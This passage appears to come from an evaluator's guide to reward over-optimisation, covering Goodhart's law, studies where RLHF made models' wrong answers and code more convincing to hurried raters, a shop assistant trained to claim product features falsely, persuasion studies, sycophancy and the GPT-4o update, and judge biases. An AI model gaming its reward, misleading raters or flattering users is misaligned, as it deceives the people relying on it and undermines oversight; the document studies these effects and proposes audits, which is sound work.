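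The third row is surprising because style there is just as likely to help a good answer as a bad one. It happens because a power-law quantity that passes a high threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose answers must score at least 10, and ξ exceeds whatever minimum it has to reach by two-thirds of that minimum on average. A good answer (G = 1) needs ξ to be at least 9, so its score averages 16 if it passes. A bad answer (G = 0) needs ξ to be at least 10, so it is less likely to pass, but its score averages about 16.7 if it does.

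From this El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb. If ρ is the correlation between M and G before selection, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1).

A correlation of 0.9 therefore justifies keeping no fewer than about the top 49% (the formula gives 48.4%), and a correlation of 0.99 no fewer than about the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is alarming because most evaluators would be very pleased with a correlation of 0.9.

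But the rule assumes that G is bounded and that ξ is independent of G and follows a power law. It was derived for correlations close to 1, and it omits a factor that depends on the power law's exponent and is about 1.4 for an exponent of 5. The rule is far too strict when the errors are normal. The correlation in the best-of-100 example was 0.71, so under the rule every answer should be kept, yet selecting one answer in a hundred raised the average G from 0 to 1.77. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a much looser limit for normal errors, which allows selecting roughly one option in fifty billion at a correlation of 0.99.

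A score's correlation with justification doesn't establish how strongly we can safely select on it. Two scores can both have a correlation of 0.9 with justification, but one may fail when we keep the top half of answers while the other still works when we keep only the top thousandth.

### Correlation can fall while quality rises

It is also a mistake to treat a falling correlation as proof that selection is doing harm. In the first worked case, with independent normal G and ξ, the two measures move in opposite directions:

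| Answers kept | Correlation between M and G among them | Their average G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top 50% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The score gets worse at ranking the selected answers because their scores are so close together. Those answers are still much better than the rejected ones, so someone who measured only the correlation in the top 1% might discard a useful score.

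Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, have a name for this. Goodhart's law is benign when the correlation goes to zero but the goal still heads for its maximum. They also define the other two terms by expected quality. In their weak form the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in their strong form it falls to its minimum. For an evaluator these are the better definitions, since readers receive answers and not correlations. (They differ from the definitions in the 2024 paper, so a claim of "strong Goodhart" can mean either of two things.)

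### When style and justification are related

So far we have assumed that style is independent of justification except in the rare bad answers, which is probably wrong for language models. An invented history can include any details that make it persuasive, but a true one is limited to what is in the minutes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. When G and ξ are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected G of answers scoring above a high threshold m is about

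m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They require G to vary more than ξ. Then a + c is positive however G and ξ depend on each other, so selection helps and Goodhart's law is benign.

The condition matters, though. Suppose style has twice the standard deviation of justification (a = 1 and b = 4) and the two have a correlation of −0.75, so that c = −1.5. Then a + c is −0.5, and the score favours badly justified answers from the start. The highest-scoring of 100 answers would have an average G of about −0.9. This failure is easy to detect because M and G are negatively correlated even in a random sample.

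Their other example is harder to detect. Here G follows an exponential distribution, ξ has a heavy tail, and large values of ξ occur mostly in answers with low G. As the threshold m rises, expected G falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b now describes the tail of ξ. A larger b means a lighter tail and a faster fall. Lighter tails are safer when G and ξ are independent, but this example shows that the rule can't be relied on when the two are related.

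El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selection does harm because the error depends on G. The error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of G, but its tails are heaviest for the worst options. As selection gets stronger, expected G falls without limit.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed error, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training, even if developers keep it close to its starting point, as they usually do. They also searched for high-scoring text to measure the tails of some reward models, and the results were encouraging because they were consistent with light-tailed error.

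The results about tails describe what happens in the limit, but even when tails are light, selection can favor bad answers well before that. Style in the second worked case has a light tail, since values beyond 10 are no more common than in a normal distribution. If a developer could generate a trillion answers, an ordinary one with a high G would usually win again, but at any number the developer could afford, the persuasive bad answers win.

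### A reward model standing in for people

To find where selecting harder on a real score starts to lower quality, researchers have to measure quality repeatedly as selection gets stronger, which is expensive with human raters. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had it compare pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how quality changed.

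They measured how far optimisation had moved the answers as d = √KL. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new system gives. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

For best-of-n selection there is an exact formula. Rank all possible answers by score from 0 to 1. A random answer is equally likely to be at any rank u, while the best of n is at rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹. KL is therefore the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

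KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This makes d about 1.2 for 10 answers, 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000, so even very large increases in n raise d only a little.

Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to the gold score for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, α is how fast quality rises at first, and β is how strongly over-optimisation reduces quality. This α is not the fraction kept in the rule of thumb. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and the gain is back to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

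They settled on the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It fitted well, which is better evidence than a good fit to the results they already had.

Larger proxy models gave higher gold scores and a lower β. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so the same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers suspected this might depend on their settings.

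They attribute the initial gap between the proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart, and most of the later fall to extremal Goodhart. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial Goodhart, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones. Their models were GPT-3 models, so the warning applies to any system an evaluator is likely to test today.

A more basic limitation of the stand-in is that these experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth. If the raters behind such a model prefer C to A, its scores partly measure style, and a rising gold score doesn't show that answers are better justified. Gao and colleagues say their setting leaves out this second gap, between the labels and what people really want, and they mention raters who choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

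### Later tests

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log C, K),

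where C is the number of comparisons and K is the KL allowed. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

Collecting more comparisons therefore raises the ceiling slowly. Going from ten thousand to a hundred million doubles log C, which raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4. Letting K grow beyond log C also makes little sense, because there is no information left for the extra optimisation to use. In best-of-n selection, n can therefore grow with the number of comparisons, although their bounds leave open whether it can grow in proportion to that number or only to its square root.

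Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the answers change, and train a new reward model on them. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds of retraining add β × d × log k to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the eighth round adds much less than the second. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

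Two other papers from 2026 measure quality against known answers instead of a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rises and then falls as best-of-n selection considers more answers. To correct this, the paper trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal responses to typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike anything the reward model can judge, so the method lowers its score. With this change, accuracy kept improving as n increased. Similarly, someone who knew the numbers in the second worked case would treat a score of 9 as a warning.

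*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning run on legal questions. These are three early checkpoints out of 476 training steps, with accuracy measured on 84 questions kept out of training:

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The fall from 0.500 to 0.333 is a difference of only 14 questions, but accuracy also fell in a larger comparison. On 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were also longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", so some of the lost accuracy may come from answers that avoid giving a verdict.

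These checkpoints from the run show no sign of the early rise that Gao and colleagues found. The logged KL at step 45 was only about 0.007, whereas picking the better of two answers already gives 0.19. The two figures may not be comparable, because training programs often log an average per token. A developer who borrowed a safe-looking KL limit from another experiment could have missed the damage.

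### Finding where quality turns

An evaluator usually can't know the tail of ξ or its relation to G, but can measure what selection does. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point beyond which true quality falls while the score keeps rising. The paper describes four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. HedgeTune, its method for locating the threshold, needs a set of answers with true scores as well as proxy scores, so someone has to check those answers.

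They also present a theorem that quality can change direction at most once as n grows under best-of-n selection. As stated, this seems too general. In the second worked case, quality starts to fall at about 90 answers, but it would rise again once the pool was large enough for ordinary answers to score above 9. That would take billions of answers, which nobody will generate for a question about a bridge, so searching for the first downturn is still reasonable.

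For best-of-n selection, the measurement could go like this:

1. Choose 200 questions like those that users ask, generate 1,000 answers to each, and score them all.
2. For each question, find the highest scorer among the first 10 answers, the first 100, and all 1,000.
3. Have someone check those winners against sources, without seeing the scores or knowing which pool each came from.
4. Plot the average checked quality against n, with the average score on the same graph.

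This takes at most 600 checks, three for each question, and using the same pool for every n avoids generating new answers. Checking the winners also finds far more persuasive bad answers than checking the same number of random answers. In the second worked case, about 19 of the 200 winners would be persuasive bad answers at n = 100, and about 126 at n = 1,000, while 200 random answers would probably include none.

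If checked quality falls between two points, the evaluator should go back to the smaller n and try a few values around it. The evaluator doesn't need to find the exact peak. In the same example, the average G is 1.46 at n = 50, 1.51 at 100 and 1.41 at 200, but these differences are smaller than the error in an average from 200 checks, which can easily be 0.15. When several values look equally good, the smallest takes the least computation and is furthest from the point where quality collapses.

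Choosing the n with the best results is also selection, so the average result at that n will slightly overstate the true quality. The evaluator should therefore measure final quality on questions that were not used to choose n.

During training, the developer can save a copy of the model at regular intervals and have people check each copy's answers, starting early because the legal model was already losing accuracy by step 30. When checked quality falls, the developer should stop or go back to an earlier copy, regardless of the reward. A new reward model, a new language model or a different kind of question can move the turning point. Correcting for one feature of style can also move it if the correction shifts the pressure to another feature. After any of these changes, the evaluator needs to draw the curve again.

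## Checking whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing

If training made a model's wrong answers harder to spot without changing its accuracy, readers would catch fewer errors. A curve of checked quality would stay flat, so a developer might conclude that the training had done no harm. Detecting the harm also requires measuring the raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept as correct.

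### Reading passages and writing programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with real people, comparing models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

The reading task came from the QuALITY dataset, whose passages run to about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Several readers with no time limit had determined which option was right. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's unit tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

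Both language models had about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and pick the better response. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

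Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the reading task, and 10 students with Python experience evaluated the programming task. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
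| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. Less effort from the evaluators can't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes for both versions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540).

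The evaluators' verdicts were poor from the start. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time, and the first group began with an error rate of 42.9% and ended up worse than chance. Getting through 5,000 tokens in three minutes would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute, so the evaluators must have judged mostly by the argument and a quick search of the passage. The experiment is therefore a fair imitation of hurried rating, but it is weak evidence of how a careful reader would do.

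The evaluators' comments help explain why they were fooled. Before training, the model often contradicted itself in its wrong answers, which helped evaluators spot them. In one case it argued for the first option at length and then defended the second. After training it stuck to one side, and the quotations and statistics it invented fitted the claim. The trained model's programs were also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

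### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code never gave the story to the reward models for the reading task. The models received only the question, the two options and the argument. Like a reward model that scores answers A and B without the council minutes, they could not check the argument against its source.

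The language model also lacked information, since during training it received only about the first 482 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough to settle the question. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. A model that can't find the answer will be right about half the time however it chooses, so it could improve only its argument.

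They then corrected the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before choosing. Their instructions to the reward model also marked each quotation as verified or unverified. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up. (Their appendix gives 36% to 70% for this setup and does not explain the difference.)

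This objection is serious, but Chandna and colleagues overstate it slightly. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing and shortened stories. Their definition of reward hacking requires accuracy to fall while reward rises. When they put both faults back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance rather than falling, so by that definition the hacking didn't return. The older model or its way of answering must have mattered too. The definition also excludes what Wen and colleagues mainly reported, which was that accuracy stayed flat while the model's arguments became more persuasive.

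They tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would accept more of the corrected model's remaining wrong answers, which were still 28% of the total.

Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, since people who rate answers often can't consult a whole source either, and that human judges in an earlier study hadn't had the full story. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other ways to check an argument. Wen and colleagues' defence is a good reason to run such an experiment, but a weaker reason to present the result as what standard training does, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about stories will normally supply the stories. A table in the appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper shows that the reward models' inputs left out the story, but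 the main text never discusses the omission.

Nobody has disputed that people with the passage on screen accepted many more wrong answers from the model after this training. The experiment shows what can happen when the reward is assigned without access to the evidence, which is fairly common, but it no longer gives a usable estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

The programming result is more reliable, because its reward came from running the code and didn't depend on a story. However, the training setup cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, and there were only ten evaluators. Still, optimising against a hurried check produced programs that were better at passing such checks, which is the study's most direct evidence of the effect.

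One of Wen and colleagues' controls also points to the reward as the cause. They trained the same models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had under the imperfect rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't seem to make wrong answers so much more persuasive. In the reading task, however, the reward was only for choosing the right option, so it didn't encourage good explanations. The explanations became unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

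### A shop assistant that aims to please

A model that argues for a wrong answer may not know the right one, or may know it and argue for the wrong one anyway. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues separated these cases by controlling what the model was told. A simulated customer, who can see only the prices of three products, asks an assistant about a feature such as 5G. The assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, that it lacks the feature, or neither.

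They compared the language model Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. These are the shares of responses claiming that the product had the feature:

| Information given to the assistant | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common in the test, so the assistant's information supported about 73% of its positive claims before training and only about 39% after. If someone had claimed that every product had the feature, the same information would have supported 33% of those claims. After training, the assistant's yes was therefore almost useless to the customer, although it sounded more helpful. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating.

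Liang and colleagues also wanted a number for Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model asserts with the probability it gives the same statement in a separate multiple-choice question:

BI = 1 − |r|.

Here r is the correlation between p, the model's probability that a statement is true, and y, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. They calculate it as

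r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average p of the asserted and denied statements, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements asserted.

Suppose a model gives five statements a probability of 0.9 and five others 0.1. If it asserts the first five and denies the rest, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts everything except one of the unlikely five, the average probability is 0.54 for the statements it asserts and 0.10 for the one it denies. σ is 0.4 and q is 0.9, so r is 0.33 and the index is 0.67. A systematic liar, who asserts only the unlikely five, has r = −1 and an index of 0, which fits Frankfurt's view that liars keep track of the truth.

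The index rose by 0.285 after training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming less committed to reporting what it had been told, rather than becoming confused about the products. The table supports their interpretation, since the model had the information when it made the false claims.

The index is less useful for judging whether an answer is true. A model that gives 1928 a probability of 0.95 and confidently says that the bridge opened in 1928 scores very well, even if the date is wrong. The index is also undefined for a model that asserts everything, because there are no denied statements to average, even though such a model would be the clearest case of bullshitting. An evaluator who uses the index should also report the rates of true and false claims.

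These results may not extend far beyond the shop. The models with RLHF had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the customers' situations were artificial, and a language model classified the responses. Effects were much smaller outside the shop. Paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, became 57.8 percentage points more common in the shop, about 8 points more common in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, and about 4 points more common on political questions. Human raters barely agreed with one another about which responses contained this and similar faults. The claims about product features are better evidence because they can be checked against a written record.

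The choice of target probably matters most. The ratings came before the customer could discover whether the phone had 5G. A rating collected a week later would have been lower because of the false claim. The experiment is still relevant to chatbots, since a thumbs-up button under an answer usually collects an early rating too.

### When more persuasive means less accurate

Much larger studies have examined models explicitly told to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They measured how much each person's opinion changed and checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. A language model with web search did most of the checking, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

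About 81% of the claims were rated as more accurate than not, but the share fell under the conditions that persuaded people most. The most persuasive instruction told the model to present facts and evidence. With that instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

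In a comparison that resembles the training an evaluator would worry about, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion and used it to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. In open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points and hardly changed persuasion.

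The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. People seem to respond to the number of factual claims, and a model pressed to make more of them seems to run out of true ones.

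In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made more claims, and a larger share of them were false. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 and 16.0% over all conditions. That is about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

A model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among open models with identical fine-tuning, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Accuracy fell when people changed the instructions or the later training to make a model more persuasive. These were also political conversations in which the model had a side to argue, so the percentages don't transfer to factual questions such as when a bridge opened.

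A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI moved opinions by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Raters should probably not rely on their confidence that they can resist a persuasive answer. But a change of opinion is not necessarily a mistake, so measuring harm still requires checking what people came to believe.

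### Agreeing with the user

Models can also win approval by agreeing with people. Researchers call this sycophancy when the user's belief is false or unwise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes it more common.

In an idealised version of RLHF with a KL penalty, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is how strongly the developer optimises. Let p be the chance that the untrained model agrees with a user's false belief. After training the chance is

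p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × c),

where a is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and c is its average over correcting ones. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when a is larger than c.

Suppose a user mistakenly writes, "I think the bridge opened in 1928", and the model agrees 30% of the time before training for approval. If every agreeing answer scores one point higher than a correction, the chance of agreement rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2, where a higher β means stronger optimisation. If corrections score one point higher instead, it falls to 14% at β = 1. Mild optimisation is safer for a model that rarely makes the mistake, since a 1% chance of agreement rises only to about 2.7% at β = 1.

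Because the formula averages an exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make *a* larger than *c* even if corrections score better on average. Comparing average rewards gives the right direction when β is small, but under stronger optimisation the developer also has to look at the highest-scoring answers.

To find out which case is usual, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. An average over all questions could therefore hide the sycophancy that a reward model encourages on some of them.

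They offer the plausible conjecture that the bias may be strongest when the person who asks a question also rates the answers, since someone with a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it. They also prove that subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward of agreeing answers prevents the increase with the least change to the rest of the training. In the bridge example, the penalty is one point. They haven't tested this minimal version. Any penalty also needs a detector that can recognise agreement with a false belief, and in the bridge example a detector would be little help without the correct opening date.

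### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the product's weekly users at about 500 million. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

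The update, among other things, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes, so the thumbs-up reward is a likely but unproven contributor.

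The review's failure is better documented. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the favourable user results, a decision it later called wrong. If training shifts a model towards pleasing its users, measuring their approval will make that fault look like an improvement.

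### Whose approval?

Training on human feedback encourages different errors depending on who gives the feedback and what they can check, though people often use that phrase for all of these cases.

When raters are hurried, training on their judgments favours answers whose errors take longer to find than the raters have. The programming experiment fits this description well, because its two simplest tests represented what a person would try in a few minutes. The first reading experiment fits less well, because the people whose judgments trained its reward model had no time limit, and only the later evaluators were hurried. Its reward failed because the reward model did not have access to the story.

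Users have a different weakness. They ask about things that matter to them, often already believing or hoping for a particular answer, and they usually rate the answer before acting on it. Training on their approval therefore favours agreement and good news, as in the shop. Giving them more time wouldn't help much unless they used it to find out what happened next. Chandna and colleagues also stress this difference, accepting that optimising for user feedback has made deployed systems misleading and doubting only that the Wen experiments show the same for paid annotators. The distinction between users and paid annotators is not always sharp, though. Chatbot Arena, the source of the reward they studied, collects votes from people who wrote the questions themselves.

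Using experts who have the sources and enough time removes many of these errors, but it is slow and expensive. The closest test is a control in which Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers to the reading questions, using answers that careful readers had already settled. The result suggests that models trained on informed feedback mislead people far less. But those readers had judged only which option was right. To train a model to justify its answers, experts also have to assess its reasons, or it may learn to choose 1931 and still cite an invented book.

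### A before-and-after audit

An evaluator can look for all of this with one comparison, provided the developer has kept a copy of the model from before the training:

1. Set aside questions with known answers that resemble the ones users ask, and keep them out of training.
2. Take fifty training examples and show an informed person exactly the text that the reward model will receive. If that person can't tell right answers from wrong ones, correct the inputs before training.
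3. Generate one answer to each question from each version, with the same documents and settings.
4. Have experts with the sources and no time limit decide whether each answer is right and whether its reasons support it.
5. Have ordinary raters accept or reject the same answers in the usual time. They should not know which version wrote an answer, and no rater should see the same question twice.

Step 5 gives the approval rate, and combining it with step 4 gives the false positive rate. The evaluator needs all three figures, because approval can rise for opposite reasons. In this invented example with 1,000 questions, raters accept 90% of right answers throughout:

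| | Before training | After: more accurate | After: more convincing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| Total accepted | 600 | 660 | 660 |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 150 | 120 | 210 |

A developer who measured only approval would see the same six-point improvement in both cases, even though readers would believe 30 fewer wrong answers than before in one case and 60 more in the other.

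The false positive rate can also rise because training corrects obvious errors, even if no wrong answer becomes more convincing. Suppose a model gives 400 wrong answers, of which 200 have obvious errors that raters accept 10% of the time and 200 have subtle errors that they accept 50% of the time. The overall rate is 30%. If training corrects all the obvious errors and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 50%. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In this example, the rate on those questions stays at 50%. That comparison leaves out questions the model used to get right and now gets wrong, so the evaluator should also report the total number of wrong answers accepted, which here falls from 120 to 100.

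The audit needs about 250 questions that both versions get wrong, with a separate verdict on each answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 42% at the usual 5% significance level. If both versions are wrong on the same quarter of the questions, the audit needs about 1,000 questions in all. Most of the work is in step 4.

If the false positive rate rises, the evaluator can give the wrong answers that raters accepted to new raters, with the sources open and much more time. If the new raters catch most of the errors, rating this way may be enough to fix the reward. If they don't, the next round of training needs feedback from people who know more about the subject, or from tests that don't depend on a reader's impression.

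The evaluator should also decide before the audit what result would stop a release. At OpenAI, some testers felt uneasy but the figures from users were favourable, and the company went with the figures. A rule set in advance, such as no release if the false positive rate on shared errors rises by more than ten points, would have to hold however much users liked the new version.

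## Using automated judges and correcting for style

Developers often use a program instead of paying people to rate answers. This automated judge can grade thousands of answers overnight, and boredom doesn't affect its grades. But the same biases affect every grade it gives, whereas preferences vary within a group of human raters.

### How a judge compares two answers

Two kinds of judge are common. A reward model scores each answer, and the answer with the higher score wins. A prompted judge is an ordinary language model that receives the question, both answers and some instructions, and outputs a verdict on which answer is better. The verdict can be a word, such as "first" or "second", or the probability the model assigned to each word. Averaging the verdicts over many questions gives a system's win rate.

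The order of the answers can affect the verdict, so an evaluator should run each comparison both ways. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first, and 50% when it comes second. The average, 60%, is the fairer figure, and coming first raises A's chance about ten points above it.

Neither a reward model nor a prompted judge can tell answer A from answer B by the text alone. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts also inherits the judge's blind spots. An evaluator can make it much easier for the judge to tell the answers apart by giving it the minutes or the correct year.

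### Where judges agree with people

Automated judges seem to do best when they have evidence to check against. In the political persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, a model with web search largely agreed with professional fact-checkers.

Judges can also rank whole systems much as the public does. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studies a benchmark in which each system answers 805 instructions and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The benchmark's ranking of 38 systems correlated at 0.94 with the ranking on Chatbot Arena. That agreement is impressive, but it is with internet users rather than experts, and Dubois and colleagues warn that judges often achieve it by relying on features such as length and lists. If users also like long answers, the judge will agree with them partly because it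 shares their bias, and this agreement will look like good judgment.

Agreement about systems is also weak evidence of agreement about single answers. Suppose system X gives the better answer to 60% of questions, and a judge picks the better answer only 70% of the time. X will win about 54% of the comparisons. Over 805 questions, that is enough for the judge to put X ahead about 99% of the time. But the judge still gets three verdicts in ten wrong, so it would be a poor choice for deciding which history of the bridge to publish.

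One might also expect a judge to favour its own answers. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same five systems:

| Judge | Score for GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | Score for Claude 3 Opus | Score for Mistral Large | Score for GPT-4 (June 2023) | Score for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
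| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large gave itself a much higher score than the other judges gave it, but it also scored the other systems higher. All three judges ranked the systems in the same order, and Claude and Mistral both scored GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. But the systems differed a lot in ability, so this comparison can't rule out self-preference between nearly equal systems, where it matters more.

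### Changing the style and keeping the content

An evaluator can test a judge in the same way that psychologists test readers, by changing one feature of an answer and leaving the content alone. For the bridge, the starting point might be "The bridge opened in 1931, according to the council minutes." The variants could be:

- a longer version that says the same thing in three sentences
- a version that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think"
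- a version with a heading, a bulleted list and the year in bold
- a paraphrase by a different language model

The change in score between the original and each variant estimates the judge's bias. Someone has to read a sample of the variants, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may add a fact or a mistake. The test also needs enough pairs. If a judge prefers the longer version in 120 of 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its preference runs from about 53% to 67%, so the bias could be slight or large.

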